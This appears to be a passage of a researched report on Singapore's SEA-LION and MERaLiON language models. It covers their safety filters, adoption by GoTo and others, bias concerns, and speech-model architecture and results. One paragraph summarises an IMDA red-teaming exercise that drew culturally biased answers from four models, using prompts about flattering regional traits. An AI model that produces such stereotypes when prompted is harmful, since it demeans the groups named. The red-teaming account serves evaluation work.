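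The largest SEA-Guard filter scored 79.5 out of 100 at spotting harmful prompts on the regional test and 75.2 at spotting harmful replies. Google's ShieldGemma filter scored 75.1 and 55.2. The two smaller SEA-Guard models are built on SEA-LION, but the largest and best is built on Google's unmodified Gemma 3, so the regional safety data seems to have mattered more than a regional base model.

### Sahabat-AI and GoTo

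The best-documented use of SEA-LION is Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian models whose name means "close friends". GoTo, which runs the ride-hailing app Gojek and the payment service GoPay, launched it in November 2024 with the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to Google DeepMind, the two companies built it on SEA-LION, so they started from weights that AI Singapore had already trained on regional text. The first models were based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which AI Singapore had used for SEA-LION versions 3 and 2 respectively.

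GoTo and Indosat then added Javanese and Sundanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers but were not among SEA-LION's original eleven languages. NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* lists about 448,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English.

GoTo connected Sahabat-AI to Dira, a voice assistant for using Gojek and GoPay. In June 2025, GoTo and Indosat released a 70-billion-parameter version of the model and put a public chatbot in the GoPay app, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. These are working products in a very widely used app, which is stronger evidence of use than any pilot or contest.

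GoTo's newest model, however, appears not to be built on SEA-LION. In October 2026 the company released a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak, free for commercial use. Yeo (2026) reports in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* that GoTo built it on Google's Gemma 3. AI Singapore had adapted a Gemma 3 model of the same size a year earlier, but GoTo did its own continued pre-training on about 65 billion tokens. About 40 billion were Indonesian, 16 billion English and 10 billion in the four regional languages.

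The continued pre-training took five days on 64 H200 chips, or about 7,700 chip-hours, slightly fewer than AI Singapore used for the Llama model in version 3. GoTo told Yeo that the new model beat the company's own 70-billion-parameter model and had the highest overall score among open models of similar size. It led in all four regional languages, which suggests that another model did better in Indonesian. GoTo ran these tests itself, so the results call for the same caution as AI Singapore's tests of SEA-LION.

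The model fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and GoTo already uses it to help restaurants and other merchants join its food delivery service, GoFood. The release is a mixed result for SEA-LION, because AI Singapore helped show that adapting an open model to the region was worthwhile, but GoTo, SEA-LION's best-known adopter, can now do this without AI Singapore.

### Other users and the claim of "millions"

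Google DeepMind describes the Gemma-based SEA-LION as "used by millions of people". Google supplied the base model, so it has an interest in the claim. It cites 14,000 downloads and 38 million monthly GoPay users who "have access to Dira", an assistant, but these figures do not show that millions of people use it. GoTo's chief executive said only that he expected Sahabat-AI to benefit millions.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve a whole country with it, while an automated program can download it hundreds of times. Sahabat-AI had passed 35,000 downloads by June 2025, according to DealStreetAsia. Interest in the first generation later faded, and the page for GoTo's *Sahabat-AI V1* showed fewer than 600 recent downloads across its four models in 2026.

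The Singapore government has named the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, as a user of the national language models. In February 2026 the member of parliament He Ting Ru asked whether the national language-model programme had met its goals and how the government measured this. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied, in MDDI (2026), that the authority and GoTo had used "these LLM families" to develop applications. The phrase covers both SEA-LION and MERaLiON, A\*STAR's speech-and-text models, so the authority may have used either. The ministry gave no performance figures, although she had asked for them.

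AI Singapore presented more adopters at its first SEA-LION Summit in November 2025 and described their progress in *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. Good Bards, a marketing software company, offers SEA-LION as one of the models its clients can choose. The technology services company NCS is building it into platforms for its own clients. AWARE, a women's organisation in Singapore, and the National Institute of Education are applying it to their services, but AI Singapore does not give user numbers for either.

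UN Women's project in Thailand is at an earlier stage. It would let workers file complaints by phone, in their own language, about how they are treated, and would pass the complaints to official grievance systems. At the time of the summit it was a proof of concept, and SEA-LION was to be added only at deployment.

The summit also closed the Pan-Southeast Asia AI Developer Challenge, which drew nearly 800 participants in 235 teams. The winners included an offline teaching server for remote Indonesian schools, a Thai pet insurance service and a Singaporean tool for labelling heritage photographs. The teams had about two months, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). A contest like this shows that developers are interested and that the models are easy to build with, but it gives little indication of whether anyone will still be using the entries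 a year later.

The adopters and winners named at the summit come from Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. AI Singapore names none from Vietnam, Malaysia or the Philippines, although the models support those countries' national languages.

### Bias and state influence

Version 1's answer about Suharto seemed to support the critics' fear that SEA-LION would repeat official views. Leslie Teo replied in the South China Morning Post that AI Singapore did not consider its perspective the only one and was trying to restore some balance. His colleague William Tjhi similarly told Google DeepMind that the leading models reflect the worldviews of the American West Coast and China.

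This is a good argument for having more than one kind of model, but it does not answer the critics, because a model can correct an American bias and still repeat what a government in the region wants people to believe. None of SEA-HELM's eight categories measures political slant, so its scores cannot show whether SEA-LION does this.

The annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench, a safety test, had to consider whether a text was appropriate under a country's traditions and regulations. They disagreed about criticism of the Thai royal family, which is legal, although insulting the family is not. Tasawong and colleagues created the "sensitive" label for such cases, but they count sensitive replies as harmful when they score filters. A filter that scored well could therefore block lawful political criticism. That might be acceptable in a bank's customer service chatbot, but it would be a form of censorship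 in a news archive or a school.

The choice of base model also matters here. China requires public chatbots to follow official positions on sensitive political subjects. Version 4.5 learned from the answers of a large Alibaba model, so it could have picked up some of those positions, just as the Gemma versions could have picked up American ones.

In late 2024 IMDA invited 54 specialists from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION version 3. They wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers and got 1,335 biased answers in half a day, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Most of these answers took a single prompt, and 69% were in regional languages rather than English. Questions about flattering traits were especially effective, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. These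 totals combine all four models, so they do not show whether SEA-LION's regional training made it less prone to stereotypes than the others.

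## What A*STAR is reported to have done

A\*STAR's connection with SEA-LION goes back to 4 December 2023, when the Singapore government announced the National Multimodal LLM Programme. (A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, in this case speech and text.) According to the joint announcement, A\*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), the National Research Foundation would pay the S$70 million over two years, IMDA would launch the programme with AI Singapore and A\*STAR as partners, and the National Supercomputing Centre would provide computing power.

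The partners planned to enlarge SEA-LION to between 30 and 50 billion parameters and then extend it to handle speech as well as text. A\*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) was involved in the speech extension. Agencies and companies already used its research to transcribe and translate speech. The partners hoped that its speech-text model would also detect non-verbal cues, helping SEA-LION identify what a user wanted.

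SEA-LION is older than the programme. The partners called it AI Singapore's open-source model and said they would build on its "early outcomes". Mah (2023) reports in *Singapore Budgets USD52M to Train LLM* that AI Singapore's director, Laurence Liew, said 75% of the engineers building SEA-LION had come through AI Singapore's apprenticeship scheme.

Two days after the announcement, I2R posted a shorter notice on its own website (A\*STAR, 2023). Its headline is that I2R, IMDA and AI Singapore "pioneers Southeast Asia's first large language model", with I2R named first. In the joint announcement, only the speech extension was to draw on I2R's work, whereas in the notice SEA-LION as a whole "will draw on" I2R's expertise in speech and language research. Someone who read only the notice could easily conclude that A\*STAR had helped build SEA-LION. But both texts describe plans, and the notice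 still calls SEA-LION AI Singapore's model.

The project was planned as a single model but became two families of models. AI Singapore first released a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, then reached the planned size in November 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter version based on Qwen. I2R built the speech-text model separately and released it in December 2024 as MERaLiON (Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network).

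### Who is credited with SEA-LION

Later records consistently credit AI Singapore. The version 3 paper by Ng and colleagues lists 31 authors, all from AI Singapore or Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore. *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT*, AI Singapore's model card for the larger of the paper's two models, names the organisation's products team as the developer. The same team produced version 4.8 with NVIDIA.

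The government makes the same distinction. In November 2025 Tan, a senior minister of state, called SEA-LION one of two national language models, alongside MERaLiON. IMDA credits SEA-LION to AI Singapore and MERaLiON to I2R. In their first MERaLiON paper, A\*STAR's researchers also describe SEA-LION as the work of "our partner, AI Singapore". This is especially strong evidence because A\*STAR would have had good reason to mention any share in the work.

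None of this rules out a smaller contribution. Author lists and model cards often leave out people who gave advice or passed on a dataset, and the two organisations were partners in the same programme. Researchers from the SEA-LION and MERaLiON teams also co-authored SEACrowd, a 2024 collection of datasets and tests for Southeast Asian languages.

A\*STAR researchers also had their own benchmark, SeaEval (2024), which tests how well models reason about culture and whether their abilities carry over from one language to another. Ai Ti Aw and Nancy Chen, who later worked on MERaLiON, co-wrote it with others. The SEA-LION team (Ng and colleagues) cite SeaEval and SEACrowd among the alternatives to SEA-HELM, but say they chose SEA-HELM for their main results because it best reflected the region's culture and knowledge.

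### How A\*STAR built on SEA-LION

The best-documented technical link between SEA-LION and A\*STAR is A\*STAR's use of a SEA-LION model. *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how A\*STAR's I2R joined a speech encoder to the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION version 3. A speech encoder turns sound into lists of numbers that a language model can learn to use. I2R started with the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, and tuned it on local recordings.

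The combined model answers a question about a recording in three steps:

1. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors, so each vector covers a fiftieth of a second.
2. A small network called an adaptor joins every 15 neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 100. It then converts each of these to the size of SEA-LION's token embeddings.
3. SEA-LION receives the 100 vectors as if they were tokens, together with the user's written instruction, and produces a written answer.

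The compression saves computation because the language model processes 100 positions instead of 1,500. Each position must represent about a third of a second of speech, roughly the length of a short word.

I2R trained the encoder and the adaptor in full but changed SEA-LION only lightly, with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected layers:

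new weights = W + B × A

Here W is a frozen table of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. With the width of 8 that I2R used, a 4,000 by 4,000 table requires training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Training took two days on 128 H100 chips, or about 6,100 chip-hours, less than half of what AI Singapore had used for continued pre-training of the same SEA-LION model.

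According to He and colleagues, the training data contained 260,000 hours of speech paired with instructions and answers. Much of it came from IMDA's National Speech Corpus, which holds only about 10,600 hours of Singaporean English. The team probably counted the same recordings several times, for example once with a transcript and again with a question about the content. The team also generated some examples artificially.

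### Results against a two-step system

He and colleagues also tested a simpler two-step system, in which Whisper transcribes the recording and the same version of SEA-LION works from the transcript. Error rates in the table are the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so lower is better. Higher is better in all the other rows.

| Test | MERaLiON | Whisper, then SEA-LION |
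|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Singaporeans reading sentences with local names | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Error rate, Singaporeans switching between languages | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Error rate, company earnings calls (Earnings21) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Translation, spoken English to Indonesian | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Translation, spoken Indonesian to English | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| Questions about spoken passages (Spoken-SQuAD) | 70.3 | 88.6 |
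| Questions about Singaporean public speeches | 60.3 | 73.1 |
| Recognising a speaker's gender | 99.5 | 35.3 |
| Recognising emotion (MELD) | 30.2 | 47.4 |

MERaLiON transcribed Singaporean speech better than the two-step system on all six parts of the National Speech Corpus. But the two-step system used the original Whisper, without I2R's tuning, and much of MERaLiON's training data came from the same corpus as the test recordings. The large gap on local names is therefore better evidence for the value of training on Singaporean speech than for that of joining the two models. A two-step system with the tuned Whisper would have been a fairer comparison.

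On questions about what people said, the two-step system scored highest on all eight tests. Whisper's transcripts were evidently good enough for most questions, and an unmodified SEA-LION made better use of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that the combined model lost some of its ability to follow written instructions when it was trained for speech. They planned to limit this by mixing text-only examples into later training.

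Despite having "empathetic" in its name, the model did worse on the emotion test than a system that worked from transcripts, which contain no tone of voice. The test uses dialogue from a television comedy, so the words alone may often reveal the emotion. Still, I2R was supposed to contribute non-verbal cues under the 2023 plan, and the first version used them poorly, except to recognise gender and, to some extent, accent.

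### I2R's own models

I2R also built models without SEA-LION. *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder* (Huzaifah, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 630-million-parameter speech encoder trained from scratch on 200,000 hours of recordings, mostly in English. The recordings needed no transcripts because the training program labelled each short stretch of sound by a fixed random rule. The program then hid some stretches behind noise and had the encoder predict their labels from the surrounding sound, which it could do well only by learning the patterns of speech.

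The main phase ran for about 600 hours on 128 AMD chips, or about 77,000 chip-hours. That is more than half the chip-hours used for SEA-LION's version 1, though the chips were different. I2R intended to replace Whisper's encoder in MERaLiON with this one.

Some of I2R's work on text models overlapped with AI Singapore's. Huang, Vangani and colleagues (2025), in *MERaLiON*, adapted Meta's Llama 3 8B to Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows from Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. Like AI Singapore, they used continued pre-training and merging, but they started from Meta's original model rather than a SEA-LION version of it. Two publicly funded teams in the same programme were therefore adapting Llama to some of the same languages. The duplication may have been useful for Singlish, which is not among SEA-LION's listed languages.

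### Later versions of MERaLiON

The link to SEA-LION seems to have ended after the first speech model. The government launched MERaLiON version 2 on 28 May 2025, according to MLex's *Singapore launches enhanced multimodal LLM designed for Southeast Asia* (2025). Its main model combines a newer Whisper encoder with Google's Gemma 2 9B, according to *MLX Port for Apple Silicon*. AI Singapore had adapted Gemma 2 9B to make SEA-LION version 3, but I2R went back to Google's model instead of using the adapted one.

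The model card for MERaLiON version 3 also lists Gemma 2 9B as the base and does not mention SEA-LION. MERaLiON version 3 was probably built directly on Gemma, as version 2 was, but the listing alone does not prove this because SEA-LION version 3 descends from the same Gemma model. I2R may have decided that SEA-LION's regional text training added too little once heavy speech training had changed the model.

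One weakness of version 3 suggests that this choice could have hurt its performance. In three tests of recognising the gender of Tamil speakers, the model was right 97 to 100% of the time when the question was in English, but only 51 to 68% of the time when it was in Tamil. Guessing would score about 50%. The recordings were the same, so the model must have struggled with the written Tamil. In the other languages, the wording of the question made little difference. SEA-LION's training had raised Gemma's score on Tamil tasks from 52.3 to 58.8, so it might have helped here, although nobody appears to have tested this.

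Version 3 accepts recordings of up to five minutes, up from 30 seconds in the first version. I2R compared it with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Audio and Alibaba's Qwen3 Omni, using a language model to grade the answers. Version 3 had the best average on questions that depend on both the words and how they are said (57.0, against 54.5 for the next best). It came a close second on questions about spoken content and on recognising age, and second to Qwen3 Omni on recognising gender. I2R thus made progress on non-verbal cues, which the 2023 plan had assigned to it.

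A\*STAR's transcription results are stronger. *MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR* gives an error rate of 12.5% on Singaporean English for the version offered as an online service, compared with 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.3% for the older GPT-4o. The smaller model that anyone can download has an error rate of 7.6% in Thai, down from 35.1% for its larger predecessor. Most of the recordings used to test mixed-language speech are private, so outsiders cannot fully check those results. The model card does not name the language model inside MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR.

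### The consortium and UOB

The government set up a consortium alongside version 2 to get companies using MERaLiON. At the launch, the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said the model was relevant to about 450 million people who mainly use its languages, according to GovInsider's *Singapore launches upgraded version of Southeast Asia’s LLM MERaLiON*. That figure is for potential users. IMDA lists twelve founding members, including DBS Bank, Grab, Microsoft and the National Supercomputing Centre. The members share data and expertise and build trial applications, such as customer support in several languages and tools that detect emotion in health care.

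A clearer case of adoption came on 18 November 2026, when the Singaporean bank UOB announced that it was deploying a system based on MERaLiON. *UOB to deploy A\*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions* (Cher, 2026) reports that the system will help the bank's relationship managers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. It interprets customers' questions across languages and accents, then shows relevant product details and risk warnings to the manager, who still gives the advice.

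The bank lists seven supported languages and dialects, including Cantonese and Hokkien but not Indonesian. Hokkien may be the hardest in practice. Even A\*STAR's online service has a 36% error rate in Hokkien, so a manager would be wise to confirm what a Hokkien-speaking customer asked before relying on the system's prompts.
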